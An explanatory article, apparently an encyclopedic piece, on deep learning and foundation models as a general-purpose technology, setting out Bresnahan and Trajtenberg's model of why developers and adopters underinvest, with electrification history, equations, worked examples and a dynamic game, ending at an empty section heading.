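# Deep learning as a general-purpose technology, and why developers and adopters fail to coordinate

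## What is a general-purpose technology, and why is deep learning called one?

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving for a long time, and that makes its users' own innovation more worthwhile. The steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor are the standard examples. Since the late 2010s economists have asked whether deep learning, the technique behind today's language, image and speech models, belongs with them. (Economists often shorten the term to "GPT". The same letters in the names of OpenAI's models stand for "generative pre-trained transformer" and have no connection with it.)

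Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out the usual form of the idea in *General Purpose Technologies* (1992). Economists usually cite the later version, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wanted to know why a few inventions seem to drive whole eras of growth while most do not. Their main result is that if the makers and users of such a technology meet only in arm's-length trade, buying and selling at a posted price with no joint planning, both sides will innovate "too little, too late". So if deep learning is a general-purpose technology, the developers that train AI models and the adopters that use them are probably both investing less than would be in their joint interest.

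### Deep learning and foundation models

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) describe the training procedure in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*. The program computes an output, measures how far it is from the actual result, and changes the weights to narrow the gap. After enough examples, the network also gives good answers for new inputs, without anyone writing the rules by hand. "Deep" refers to the many layers of arithmetic between input and output.

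In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues developed ways to adjust the weights across several layers, but for about two decades neither more data nor more layers seemed to help much. New algorithms in the mid-2000s changed that. In 2012 a deep network did surprisingly well in ImageNet, a contest to identify what photographs show, and commercial interest followed.

At that stage the method was general, but each application, such as faces, the game of Go or drug molecules, still needed its own network and its own data. Cockburn and colleagues noted in 2018 that the recent advances applied to fairly narrow problems and took a good deal of human planning.

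A foundation model is general in a stronger sense, because the same model can draft a contract, write software or answer a customer. A developer first trains one very large network on broad data. A language model, for example, is trained to predict the next word or fragment of a word in an enormous body of text. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Adopters then fit it to their own work by giving it written instructions, connecting it to their documents and tools, or training it a little more on their own examples.

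This matters for the economics because the general-purpose technology is now a product with a maker, successive versions and usually a price per use. Some developers, though, release open weights, which anyone can download and run. When Cockburn and colleagues wrote, the core algorithms were in the public domain and data was the scarce input, so it was harder to say who was selling the technology to whom.

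### A few technologies at the top, many sectors below

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg picture the technologies of a period as a tree, which in the simplest case has two levels. The top level contains a few basic technologies, perhaps only one. The bottom level contains the application sectors, the many industries and product types that use the basic technology. These sectors don't need to have anything in common except that they buy the same input. Transistors went first into hearing aids, then into radios, then into televisions and computers. After the microprocessor arrived, electronic circuits spread into cars, aircraft and medical scanners.

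An industry is an application sector only if it uses the technology, can earn a return on its own research, and makes more profit as the technology improves. The theory doesn't cover industries that buy the technology but have nothing to invent that builds on it.

For AI, foundation models would sit at the top, with hospitals, banks, law firms and software companies below. Using only two levels simplifies the structure, as it did for computers. Deep learning itself uses semiconductors, and there is often an application builder between the developer and the hospital, selling products based on the developer's model.

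A technology is general-purpose because it performs a generic function, which is a single operation that many products and production processes need, or could use if somebody redesigned them. For the steam engine and later the electric motor, the function was continuous rotary motion. It was not obvious in advance how widely rotary motion could be used. Sewing, polishing and cutting seemed to be manual tasks, and doing them with a rotating shaft took both ingenuity and a steep fall in the price of power.

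For electronics, the function is binary logic. A watch or a washing machine works through a series of steps that turn an input into a result, and a circuit of simple on-off elements can carry out most of those steps. The circuit often needs many more parts than the few gears it replaces. But its elements are identical, while gears come in many sizes, so manufacturers could make the elements in huge volumes at an ever lower cost, and the savings more than made up for the extra parts.

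Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, say that the generic function of deep learning is prediction in the statistical sense, which means using available information to estimate missing information. They describe advances in AI as a fall in the cost of prediction. This description fits a network that screens molecules or flags a suspicious payment.

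Foundation models suggest the generation of text, code and actions as a second candidate, alongside prediction. The two are mechanically close, since a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. But Bresnahan and Trajtenberg name the function by what the user gets out of the machine (rotary motion rather than electromagnetic induction), and by that rule a firm that has a model write and test a program is buying generation. Prediction still seems the better description for drug screening or fraud detection. The point about standard parts holds either way. A giant network is a very wasteful way to sort a company's mail, but it may still cost less than writing and maintaining a program for that one job.

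The choice matters in practice because the function determines who gains most. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study of 86,879 US business establishments in 2000. Establishments in less populated areas were more likely to have adopted email and web browsing, presumably because cheap communication with the outside world was worth more to them. Complex internal software was more common in big cities, where expertise was easier to find. By the same reasoning, cheap prediction should matter most to firms that make many uncertain decisions, and cheap generation to firms that spend heavily on producing documents and software.

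### The three traits

A general-purpose technology is widely used because its function is generic. Its continued improvement, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call technological dynamism, comes from research and experience that keep making it more efficient at that function. Users get lower prices for the same performance, better quality, or both. The price of a kilobit of computer memory fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to under one cent by the time of their paper.

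Improvement also widens use, because industries that had found the technology too expensive or too crude start to buy it. Early versions can be very crude. Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, recalls that the first electronic digital computer, the ENIAC, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long. People who saw almost no market for computers around 1950 were roughly right about that machine, but they didn't foresee how much computers would improve.

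The remaining trait, innovational complementarity, is the most important one in the theory. An advance in the technology raises the return on its users' research and development, and an advance by the users raises the return on improving the technology. For example, a faster microprocessor makes it worthwhile to design a new computer around it, and the new computer increases sales of microprocessors, which helps to fund the next one. An input can be useful without this trait, as when a lower price saves buyers money but doesn't make it more profitable for them to invent. Later economists use the term co-invention for the new products, processes, skills and forms of organisation that adopters must create to benefit from the technology.

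The definition is now in official use. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), part of a US government series on science and engineering, gives the same three traits. Its examples include the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering, as well as steam and electricity. Whether such a broad category is still useful is disputed.

### What the electric motor did to the factory

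Bresnahan and Trajtenberg credit much of their understanding of innovational complementarity to an essay by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, *Technological interdependence in the American economy* (1983). Rosenberg objected to histories that focus on a few dramatic inventions and their inventors, and argued that a new technology's contribution to productivity also depends on other, less noticeable technologies. Paul David, another economic historian, made a similar argument in a 1990 article on the dynamo and the computer. Electricity gave factories a new source of power, but productivity across the economy rose only after a great deal of further invention.

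Devine (1983) describes the factory side of the story in *From Shafts to Wires*. In a typical steam-powered plant, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. The engine, shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use. If a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped, and if the engine broke, the entire factory could stop.

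Factory owners first used the electric motor as a substitute for the engine and left everything else in place. At one Connecticut textile mill in the 1890s, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Some firms then moved to group drive, which gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Unit drive, which put a motor on every machine, came last and became the most common arrangement only around the 1920s. Motors accounted for less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in US manufacturing in 1899, just under 25% in 1909, over 53% in 1919 and about 78% in 1929. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg put the share at over 80% by 1930.

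The energy savings were small. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, and power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a unit of output, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost. But an engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 or 30%, or even more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts, and the average factory may well have done worse. Even if the reports exaggerated a good deal, the gains in output would still exceed the energy savings.

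The extra output came from redesign. As Rosenberg wrote in a passage that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg quote, "Machines and tools could now be put anywhere efficiency dictated." Owners arranged machines in the order of the work, ran overhead cranes through the space where the shafts had been, installed better lighting, and extended buildings without rebuilding the power system. Toolmakers also had to invent. In 1904 one engineer demanded a complete redesign of machine tools around the motor, but a 1928 textbook reported only a trend in that direction.

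National figures broadly fit this account. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, calculate that total factor productivity in US manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Capital productivity rose along with electrification, and the link grew stronger over the decade.

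But electricity probably doesn't explain the whole surge. David and Wright also attribute part of it to the end of mass immigration from Europe. Hourly industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, and employers responded by choosing and using workers more carefully.

Devine also notes that when American factories had earlier switched from water power to steam, they kept their shafts and belts and changed little in their layout. This makes it harder to put steam in the same category as electricity, although steam did lead to a great deal of invention elsewhere, such as in shipping. The same technology can transform one application sector and simply replace an existing input in another, which is a reason to look for innovational complementarity industry by industry.

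Users also influenced suppliers. Steam turbines made electricity cheaper, and larger turbines had lower unit costs, so power companies needed more demand to take full advantage of them. Factories built around unit drive helped create that demand. To attract such customers, the Detroit Edison Company offered in 1905 to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation free of charge.

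### The case for deep learning

Cockburn and colleagues made an early and careful case for calling deep learning a general-purpose technology. They split artificial intelligence into three branches. In their view, work on symbolic systems, which try to reproduce reasoning with explicit rules, had stalled. Industrial robots were useful but specialised, although robots that sense and respond to their surroundings might prove general-purpose. Deep learning seemed able to meet all the criteria, and it might also change how research is done.

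They called their argument largely speculative before turning to data on publications and patents. One of their main examples was Atomwise, a start-up that used neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs. At the time, no drug found this way had reached the market. Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI is a general-purpose technology, though they say this is still an open question.

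A company that adds a language model to an existing procedure without changing it is roughly like the mill that attached an electric motor to its old shafts. The company may save some money, but the theory is about what happens when companies redesign the work and the redesign gives developers a reason to build something better.

### Two externalities, and innovation on both sides

These traits lead to two kinds of unpaid benefit. The vertical externality arises between developers and adopters, because an innovation by either benefits the other and the innovator is not fully paid for that benefit. For example, a toolmaker who redesigned a lathe around the electric motor made electricity more valuable, and the power company kept part of the gain. The horizontal externality arises among application sectors, when demand from one sector pays for improvements that all of them can use. For example,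 one industry's orders justified a larger turbine, and every customer got cheaper power.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's paper is about the rate of innovation, unlike studies of how a finished product spreads. In their basic model, the number of industries that use the technology varies. When they analyze change over time, they deliberately leave out its spread and let all the application sectors move together, to study how quickly the technology and its applications improve in response to each other. Counting the firms that use AI is therefore not enough to show whether this mutual improvement is happening. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model and changes nothing else has adopted the technology, but apart from the revenue, it has given the developer no new reason to make a better one.

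## Why do developers and adopters each invest too little?

Because of innovational complementarity, how much a developer and an adopter should each spend on their own innovation depends on how much the other spends, but neither controls the other's budget.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg study this situation with a model of a single period. The developer and all the application sectors choose at the same time how much to invent, and each takes the others' choices as given. They deal with each other only at arm's length. (The paper also has a version with repeated rounds of innovation. The single period is the limiting case in which nobody can forecast the other side's next move.)

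### The adopter's choice

An application sector, labelled $a$, faces a general-purpose technology with price $w$ and quality $z$. For a microprocessor, quality would include the number of transistors and the clock speed. The sector chooses its own technology level $T_a$, which stands for how good its products are or how efficiently it makes them. Reaching that level takes research costing $C_a(T_a)$, and each further step costs more than the last. The sector maximises

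$$\pi_a(w, z, T_a) - C_a(T_a)$$

where $\pi_a$ is its gross payoff, meaning what it earns before paying for research. The payoff rises with $z$ and $T_a$ and falls with $w$.

The central assumption is innovational complementarity, which now gets an exact definition:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \pi_a}{\partial z \, \partial T_a} \geq 0$$

The inequality is strict whenever the sector buys any of the technology. The complementarity holds in both directions because the order of the two derivatives doesn't matter.

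The sector keeps raising $T_a$ until the next step would add as much to its research cost as to its payoff. If $z$ goes up, each step pays more, so the sector goes further. The size of the response is

$$\frac{dT_a}{dz} = \frac{\partial^2 \pi_a / \partial z \, \partial T_a}{C_a'' - \partial^2 \pi_a / \partial T_a^2}$$

The numerator is positive because of complementarity. The denominator is positive as long as research costs rise faster than research returns, which must hold for the adopting sector to have a best choice. So its best $T_a$ rises with $z$.

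Price and quality also determine which sectors adopt the technology. A sector adopts it if the payoff at least covers the sector's research cost. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that the order in which sectors adopt is the same at every price and quality. As quality $z$ rises or price $w$ falls, more sectors join in that order.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats foundation models as general-purpose inputs whose value in a particular application often depends on substantial further adaptation. Adopters' investment is therefore important, but complementarity also requires that a better model make them want to invest more, and the need for adaptation doesn't establish that.

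*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) presents a formal model of AI markets in which a developer supplies inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests, and application builders put effort into the products they build on it. Better inference improves a builder's product and attracts more customers, which increases the return on further effort. Some of those customers come from rival builders, though, so the effect should be smaller when every builder gets the same improvement at once.

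*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies the opposite case, where investment by one side reduces the other's incentive to invest. A model provider and the firms that use its model can both collect data to train the model against mistakes, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. Data from the two sources add up, and each extra batch helps less than the one before, so when the provider collects more, each firm has less reason to collect its own.

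Complementarity therefore depends on the kind of work adopters do. It seems a reasonable assumption for work that builds on a better model, such as redesigning a procedure around it, but a poor one for work that makes up for a model's defects, because a better model makes much of that work unnecessary. A good deal of adopters' AI spending probably goes to making up for defects, and the theory gives no reason to expect that spending to grow as models improve.

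### The developer's choice

The developer sells each unit at price $w$ and has a constant cost $c$ of supplying one more unit. For a foundation model, $c$ is mainly the cost of the computing needed to answer another request. Its profit before research costs is

$$\pi_g = (w - c) \sum_a X_a(w, z, T_a)$$

where $X_a$ is the amount that sector $a$ buys. The developer chooses $z$ to maximise this profit minus its own research cost $C_g(z)$. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg treat the developer side as one firm selling one version at one price. The firm may set the price that a monopolist would set, but most of the argument only needs $w$ to be above $c$.

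The developer responds to adopters' inventions only if an improvement in $z$ raises sales by more when $T_a$ is high. Complementarity in adopters' payoffs doesn't guarantee this, so Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume it. The assumption could fail for AI if a better model finished the same job in fewer requests. Adopters would value the improvement highly but might not buy more units.

If the assumption holds, the developer's response curve slopes upward too. An advance in any one sector gives the developer a reason to raise $z$, and a higher $z$ gives every sector a reason to raise its $T_a$.

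### Where the two responses meet

In equilibrium, each side's choice is its best response to the other's. On a graph with $z$ on one axis and $T$ on the other, the equilibria are the points where the two response curves cross. Two upward-sloping curves can cross more than once. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg say there will typically be several equilibria, with at least a "low" one and a "high" one if the curves flatten out as they rise. They presumably assume that neither side would invent anything if the other did nothing, which puts one crossing at zero.

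Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, worked out when such games have more than one equilibrium. Their subject was unemployment, but their results apply to games in general. They distinguish spillovers, where one player's action changes the payoffs of others, from strategic complementarity, where it changes what the others want to do. Strategic complementarity is necessary for several equilibria but not sufficient. At some level of the others' actions, a player must also match an increase by them at least one for one.

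Their players are all alike, whereas here a developer is on one side and adopters are on the other, so the equivalent condition depends on how each side responds to the other. Suppose adopters raise $T$ by one unit and the developer responds by raising $z$. If the higher $z$ always leads adopters to raise $T$ by less than one unit, there is only one equilibrium.

A low equilibrium also need not last. For example, the response curves $T = \sqrt{z}$ and $z = \sqrt{T}$ cross at 0 and at 1. If the developer reaches $z = 0.01$, adopters choose $T = 0.1$. The developer then raises $z$ to about 0.32, adopters raise $T$ to about 0.56, and both continue to rise towards 1. With curves of this shape, any small accidental move away from zero is enough to start this process.

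A trap lasts only if responses are weak at first and strong later. Decisions about whether to take part could produce this pattern. For example, a hospital may ignore small improvements in a model and redesign its work only once the model is good enough. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg note that each possible group of participating sectors has its own equilibrium, and that these equilibria matter if sectors are slow to join.

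They then compare the social optimum with the best equilibrium, which has the most sectors and the highest levels of technology. This rules out the trap as an explanation, because if the market falls short even in that equilibrium, the shortfall can't be due to pessimism or bad luck.

The two failures need different remedies. A trusted party might get the market out of a low equilibrium just by announcing that everyone is moving to the high one, since each firm would want to move if it expected the others to. An announcement can't take the market beyond its best equilibrium, because each side would gain by investing a little less than announced.

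Cooper and John use "coordination failure" for cases where everyone would benefit if all players changed together, but no single player has a reason to start. They show that when spillovers are positive, all players prefer the equilibria with more activity, and that even the best equilibrium has too little.

### Why even the best equilibrium falls short

The benchmark is an imaginary planner who wants the largest total surplus. The planner charges $c$ for each unit, because that is what another unit costs to supply, and chooses $z$ and every $T_a$ to maximise

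$$\sum_a \pi_a(c, z, T_a) - \sum_a C_a(T_a) - C_g(z)$$

The planner chooses each $T_a$ by the same rule as the sector does, but with a price of $c$ instead of $w$. The price affects research because adopters with more advanced technology use more of the input. Suppose a law firm redesigns contract review so that a language model reads every document instead of a sample. The firm will send far more text through the model and pay the developer a markup on each piece, so its return on the redesign is lower than the total return. At any given $z$, adopters therefore choose a lower $T_a$ than the planner would.

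On the other side, the planner raises $z$ until the gains to all adopters from a further improvement just cover the cost. The developer looks only at the gain in its own profit. Here the argument needs one more assumption:

$$\frac{\partial \pi_g}{\partial z} \leq \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_a}{\partial z}$$

This assumption means that the developer gains no more from a small improvement than the adopters do in total. If it holds, the developer also chooses a lower $z$ than the planner would, at any given level of the adopters' technology.

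Both response curves are thus too low, and because both slope upward, each shortfall makes the other worse. Starting from the planner's optimum, adopters facing the markup cut $T$. The developer cuts $z$, partly because its reward is too small and partly because its customers are now doing less with the technology. Adopters then cut $T$ again. If some sectors drop out, the market shrinks and the developer cuts $z$ further. The process ends with lower quality, lower technology in every sector and no more sectors than the planner would choose. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg prove this as their main proposition about the single period.

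The proposition also relies on Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's assumption that a sector's payoff rises and falls with its contribution to society. This holds if, for example, the sector's firms are perfectly competitive and $\pi_a$ measures the benefit to their customers. Real sectors can depart from this assumption in either direction. Tsoy finds that competition among the firms using a model generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The proposition covers only the part of the shortfall that comes from the link with the developer, and other forces within a sector could add to that shortfall or offset it.

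### Does the assumption about the developer hold for AI?

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg recognise that their assumption about the developer's gain is the one most open to doubt. They cite Michael Spence's 1975 work on monopoly and quality for the point that a seller's gain from higher quality generally differs from its buyers' gain. They concede that the inequality could go the other way, but think their version more plausible because it implies that the developer's share of the surplus doesn't grow as quality rises. The proposition might hold even if the inequality were reversed, but they could not say in which cases.

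Foundation model developers also compete with each other, so part of what a developer earns from a better model is profit taken from other developers. The developer counts this as a gain, but for society it is only a transfer. If the effect were large enough, developers would invest too much.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) try to measure whether developers invest too little in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They use weekly data from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where application builders buy access to many companies' models. For a small improvement in one company's model, they compare the profit it takes from rivals with the benefit to buyers that the company doesn't capture. The lost profit is about 0.74 times the uncaptured benefit, so investment is too low. By their calculation, a social planner would value a marginal improvement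 17% more than the developer does.

The finding that the ratio is below one comes largely from the method. Under Zhang and colleagues' demand model and pricing rule, the ratio is always below one as long as some buyers use an alternative outside the competing proprietary models, such as an open-weights model. This is because a buyer who switches from that alternative to a better proprietary model gains, and no proprietary rival loses profit. But they also calculate the ratio from several estimates of how strongly buyers respond to price, combined with a range of observed profit margins. These calculations could have given a ratio above one, but the results ranged from 0.15 to 0.89.

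Another limit is that OpenRouter's customers switch models easily, and the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts. The calculation also holds each buyer's scale fixed, so it leaves out any further invention that a better model would prompt, which is the feedback that matters most here. Overall, the evidence moderately supports the assumption, but that support could weaken, because the headline ratio rose from 0.64 before May 2025 to 0.79 afterwards as buyers used the outside alternatives less.

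The gap between planner and market also affects forecasts. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, normally calculates what a planner would do. The paper warns that this may substantially overstate growth, because participants in a real market capture only a fraction of the benefits of research. It therefore includes an optional "R&D wedge", a number that scales down the returns investors perceive. Anyone using this option needs a figure for the wedge, but the theory of general-purpose technologies implies only that the wedge should lower returns, not by how much.

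### Why a different price does not solve the problem

A monopoly developer's markup discourages adopters, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that monopoly pricing is not the main cause of the underinvestment. They consider competition and price regulation as alternatives and show that neither would solve the whole problem.

If the price equals the cost of supply, adopters have exactly the right incentive at any given quality, but the developer earns nothing to pay for research and so does none. For the developer to receive the full social return on its improvements, it would have to charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay (perfect price discrimination). Adopters would then keep nothing from their own research and would stop doing it. At any price in between, each side keeps only part of the value it creates.

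Inventors capture only part of the value of their inventions, which economists call the problem of appropriability. In the vertical externality, developers and adopters both face this problem, and anything that eases it for one side makes it worse for the other.

The same difficulty arises whenever people produce something together and divide the proceeds. Rasmusen (1987) restates Bengt Holmström's 1982 theorem that no contract dividing all of a team's output among its members can lead them to choose efficient levels of effort. Each member would have to receive everything that their last bit of effort added. With a developer and one adopter, this would require paying out twice the value added.

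AI markets come close to both extremes. Zhang and colleagues report a median gross margin of 0.73 for models on sale, so nearly three quarters of the typical price is markup over the cost of serving the request. They treat open-weight models as an alternative sold at cost. An adopter that runs such a model keeps nearly all the gain from its own inventions, but the company that trained the model must recover its research costs another way.

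A more promising idea is for the developer to charge a fixed subscription fee and supply each use at cost. Additional use then carries no markup, so the law firm in the earlier example would keep the full return on its redesign. In principle this could solve the whole problem, but the developer would have to improve the technology first, know exactly what each adopter stood to gain, and set a fee equal to that gain before the adopter spent anything on research. Adopters would then make efficient choices, and the developer would collect the full value of its improvement.

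The claim that no price can work depends partly on timing and information. In practice, a developer doesn't know each customer's payoff, and it can raise the fee after customers have rebuilt their work around the product. Customers who expect an increase will invest less. If the two sides bargain over the fee, the developer gets only part of the gain. Tsoy includes subscription fees of this kind and finds that the provider may still underinvest in safety.

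When Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wrote, scholars and industry advocates were proposing to help American semiconductor makers with stronger intellectual property protection, limits on foreign competition and looser antitrust rules. Each measure would raise the reward for improving the technology but also change the return on the complementary investments of everyone who used semiconductors. A government would need to weigh both effects to tell whether innovation would speed up. The same applies to proposals to protect AI developers or to force their prices down.

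### A worked example

A small numerical example shows how large these effects can be. It is an illustration and does not come from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's paper.

Each of two application sectors produces a value of $T(1+z)$ and spends $T^2$ on research. The developer spends $2z^2$. Supplying the technology costs nothing once it exists, and the developer takes a share $s$ of each sector's value, which stands in for a price above cost. A higher $z$ makes each unit of $T$ worth more, which is the innovational complementarity.

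A planner would set $T = (1+z)/2$ in each sector and $z = T/2$, which gives $T = 2/3$ and $z = 1/3$. Each sector then produces a value of 8/9 and spends 4/9 on research, while the developer spends 2/9. The total surplus is 2/3, or 0.667.

If the developer takes half of the value, each sector maximises $\tfrac{1}{2}T(1+z) - T^2$ and so chooses $T = (1+z)/4$. The developer maximises half of the total value minus $2z^2$ and so chooses $z = T/4$. Together these give $T = 4/15$ and $z = 1/15$. The total surplus is then 0.418, more than a third below the maximum possible.

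The loss comes partly from weaker incentives and partly from weaker feedback between the two sides. If $z$ stayed at zero, the planner would choose $T = 1/2$, and feedback raises this by a third, to 2/3. In the market, adopters facing $z = 0$ would choose only 1/4, and feedback raises this by only a fifteenth, to 4/15. The market's feedback is also far too weak to produce a second equilibrium, because one extra unit of $T$ raises $z$ by a quarter of a unit, which in turn raises $T$ by only a sixteenth. The market is therefore well short of the optimum at its only equilibrium, rather than trapped in the worse of two.

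Both sides could do better by coordinating. Suppose they agreed on $T = 0.30$ and $z = 0.10$ and kept the equal split. Each adopter's payoff would rise from 0.071 to 0.075, and the developer's from 0.276 to 0.310. But an adopter that moved to $T = 0.30$ alone would get only 0.070, and a developer that moved to $z = 0.10$ alone would get only 0.273, so neither has a reason to go first. Even with an agreement, each side would gain slightly by doing less than it promised, so the agreement would have to be binding.

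Would a different share work better? The table gives the outcome for several values of $s$.

| Developer's share | $T$ | $z$ | Each adopter's payoff | Developer's payoff | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 15% | 0.439 | 0.033 | 0.193 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| 50% | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.071 | 0.276 | 0.418 |
| 90% | 0.051 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.093 | 0.098 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
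| Planner's optimum | 0.667 | 0.333 | | | 0.667 |

The best share is about 15%, and it yields only about 0.52. Raising the share from 15% to 50% doubles the quality of the technology but cuts the adopters' own technology by almost 40%. Above 50%, even the quality of the technology falls, because adopters invest so little that the developer has little reason to improve it.

The two sides would also disagree about the developer's share. The developer would choose exactly half and adopters would prefer zero, but neither choice maximises the total.

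The 15% figure applies only to this example. It is low because improving the technology is expensive here and adopters can produce considerable value without any improvement. If the developer's research cost half as much, the best share would be about 23%. The planner could then achieve a surplus of 1, while the market at its best share would reach about 0.56, or 56% of the possible surplus, compared with 78% before. Dividing the value between the two sides wastes a larger fraction of the possible surplus when each side could do more for the other.

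### What adopters do for one another

The horizontal externality appears when a third sector, identical to the first two, joins the example. The developer still takes half of the value, but now from three sectors instead of two, so it raises $z$ from 0.067 to 0.103. The two original sectors then raise $T$ slightly, and each one's payoff rises from 0.071 to 0.076. The third sector caused this gain but receives nothing for it. With five sectors, each would earn 0.088.

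A sector deciding whether to join ignores these effects, which is one reason too few take part. Suppose the third sector would have to pay a one-off cost of 0.08 to reorganise but could expect to earn only 0.076. It would stay out, even though its entry would have added about 0.246 to the total surplus before subtracting the cost of reorganising, roughly three times that cost.

Most of the lost gain, about 0.160, would have gone to the developer, and only 0.010 to the other two sectors combined. The horizontal externality is much smaller than the vertical one in this example. But every existing sector benefits when a new one adopts the technology, so their total benefit can grow as the technology spreads.

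Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe the quality of the technology as a public good for the sectors that use it. One sector can use a better version without leaving less for the others, and the research behind it is a fixed cost common to all of them. If the developer recovers this cost through the price, the price works like a tax on the adopters' own innovation.

*Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (Bresnahan, 2012) discusses general-purpose technologies together with "recombinant" technical change, the reuse of existing inventions in new areas. In both cases, society pays for an invention once and benefits from it in many places, but the first user has little reason to consider later users. A single buyer with very large or demanding orders can sometimes pay for improvements that smaller users would not have financed.

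Adopters help one another less when they compete for the same customers. Two companies that sell rival legal assistants built on the same model both benefit when the model improves, but each also takes business from the other. The number of separate industries that pay for a foundation model is therefore a better guide to the size of the externality than the number of customers it has.

The other condition is that the improvements one sector pays for must be useful in other sectors. Data from Zhang and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Programming accounts for about half of the classified traffic on OpenRouter, and a leading model version there loses half of its share of use within nine weeks as newer versions arrive. In translation, a leading version's share doesn't decline at all. Translators may be slow to switch, or they may have found models good enough some time ago, in which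 case the improvements that programmers' spending now funds are worth little to them.

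## How does uncertainty about the other side's next move slow both sides?

In the one-period model, developers and adopters each choose once, and they innovate too little. To explain why they also innovate too late, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg let the two sides take turns, so that each side's choice depends partly on what it expects the other to do next.

### A game of alternating releases

The framework is adapted from Maskin and Tirole's (1987) *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, III*, which studies two rival firms that take turns choosing how much to produce. In the adapted version, the developer releases a technology of quality $z$, which stays fixed for two periods. One period later, adopters bring out products or processes at technology level $T$, also fixed for two periods. The developer releases its next version one period after that. Each period lasts $\tau$, the time one side needs to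 develop its next generation once it has the other side's latest.

The assumption that firms take fixed turns is awkward for rivals, who could act at any time. It makes more sense for a chip maker and its customers, because the customers can't finish a computer until its chip exists.

Each side tries to maximise

$$\sum_{s=0}^{\infty} \delta^s \, \pi_i(z_{t+s}, T_{t+s})$$

where $\pi_i$ is side $i$'s profit in one period. The discount factor $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later periods count. Each side follows a rule that gives its next level for any current level of the other side. In equilibrium, each rule is the best reply to the other.

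For quadratic profit functions, Maskin and Tirole prove that there is exactly one equilibrium with straight-line rules, and that the firms converge to constant long-run levels from any starting point. These levels are the same as in the one-period game when $\delta = 0$, and they rise with $\delta$. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg add that a higher $\delta$ also raises $z$ and $T$ at every step toward those levels.

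In the original model, each rival produces more to make the other cut back. A developer instead improves its product further if it expects adopters to respond with inventions that raise its later sales. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg treat this difference as a technicality and say that later work extended the proof to any concave profit function. Maskin and Tirole describe that work as showing that equilibrium rules exist for every $\delta$ and approach the one-period rules as $\delta$ approaches zero. They don't say it shows that long-run levels rise with $\delta$, so the proof of that claim may be narrower than Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggest.

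### The discount factor as foresight

Economists normally calculate the discount factor from the interest rate $r$, as $\delta = e^{-r\tau}$. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg interpret it as a measure of how well each side can foresee the other's technology. A computer maker that has no idea what the next chip will do can only plan around the current one, so extreme uncertainty leads to the same behaviour as not caring about the future.

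They acknowledge in a footnote that this is a shortcut and that a full treatment would model what each side knows. The shortcut leaves out an important case, in which an adopter can't predict the details of the next version but is confident it will be better.

The earlier numerical example, with the developer taking half of the value, shows what foresight can add. Suppose the technology starts at $z = 0$ and both sides are short-sighted. Adopters choose $T = 0.25$, the developer answers with $z = 0.0625$, adopters move up to 0.266 and the developer to 0.066. The table compares this sequence with the one for $\delta = 1$, where each side fully takes the other's future responses into account. (The calculation assumes that research costs recur every period and that the two sectors move together as a single adopter.)

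| Move | Short-sighted ($\delta = 0$) | Full foresight ($\delta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters' first $T$ | 0.250 | 0.272 |
| Developer's first $z$ | 0.063 | 0.106 |
| Adopters' second $T$ | 0.266 | 0.286 |
| Developer's second $z$ | 0.066 | 0.107 |
| Long-run $T$ and $z$ | 0.267 and 0.067 | 0.286 and 0.107 |

Adopters with foresight start at a level that short-sighted adopters never reach. This is a small example of the "too late" result, and it shows that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's claim holds in at least one case with complementary investments.

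Perfect foresight raises total surplus per period only from 0.418 to 0.447, which closes about an eighth of the gap to the planner's optimum of 0.667. Each side now considers the profit it gets from the other's response, but still ignores the benefits it isn't paid for.

Foresight is worth even less when change is expensive. Maskin and Tirole add a cost of changing output and find that, as this cost grows, the long-run outcome returns to that of the one-period game. The same should hold for developers and adopters. If a hospital will barely change its procedures whatever the next model can do, the developer gains little by anticipating the hospital's response.

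### How shared information shortens the delay

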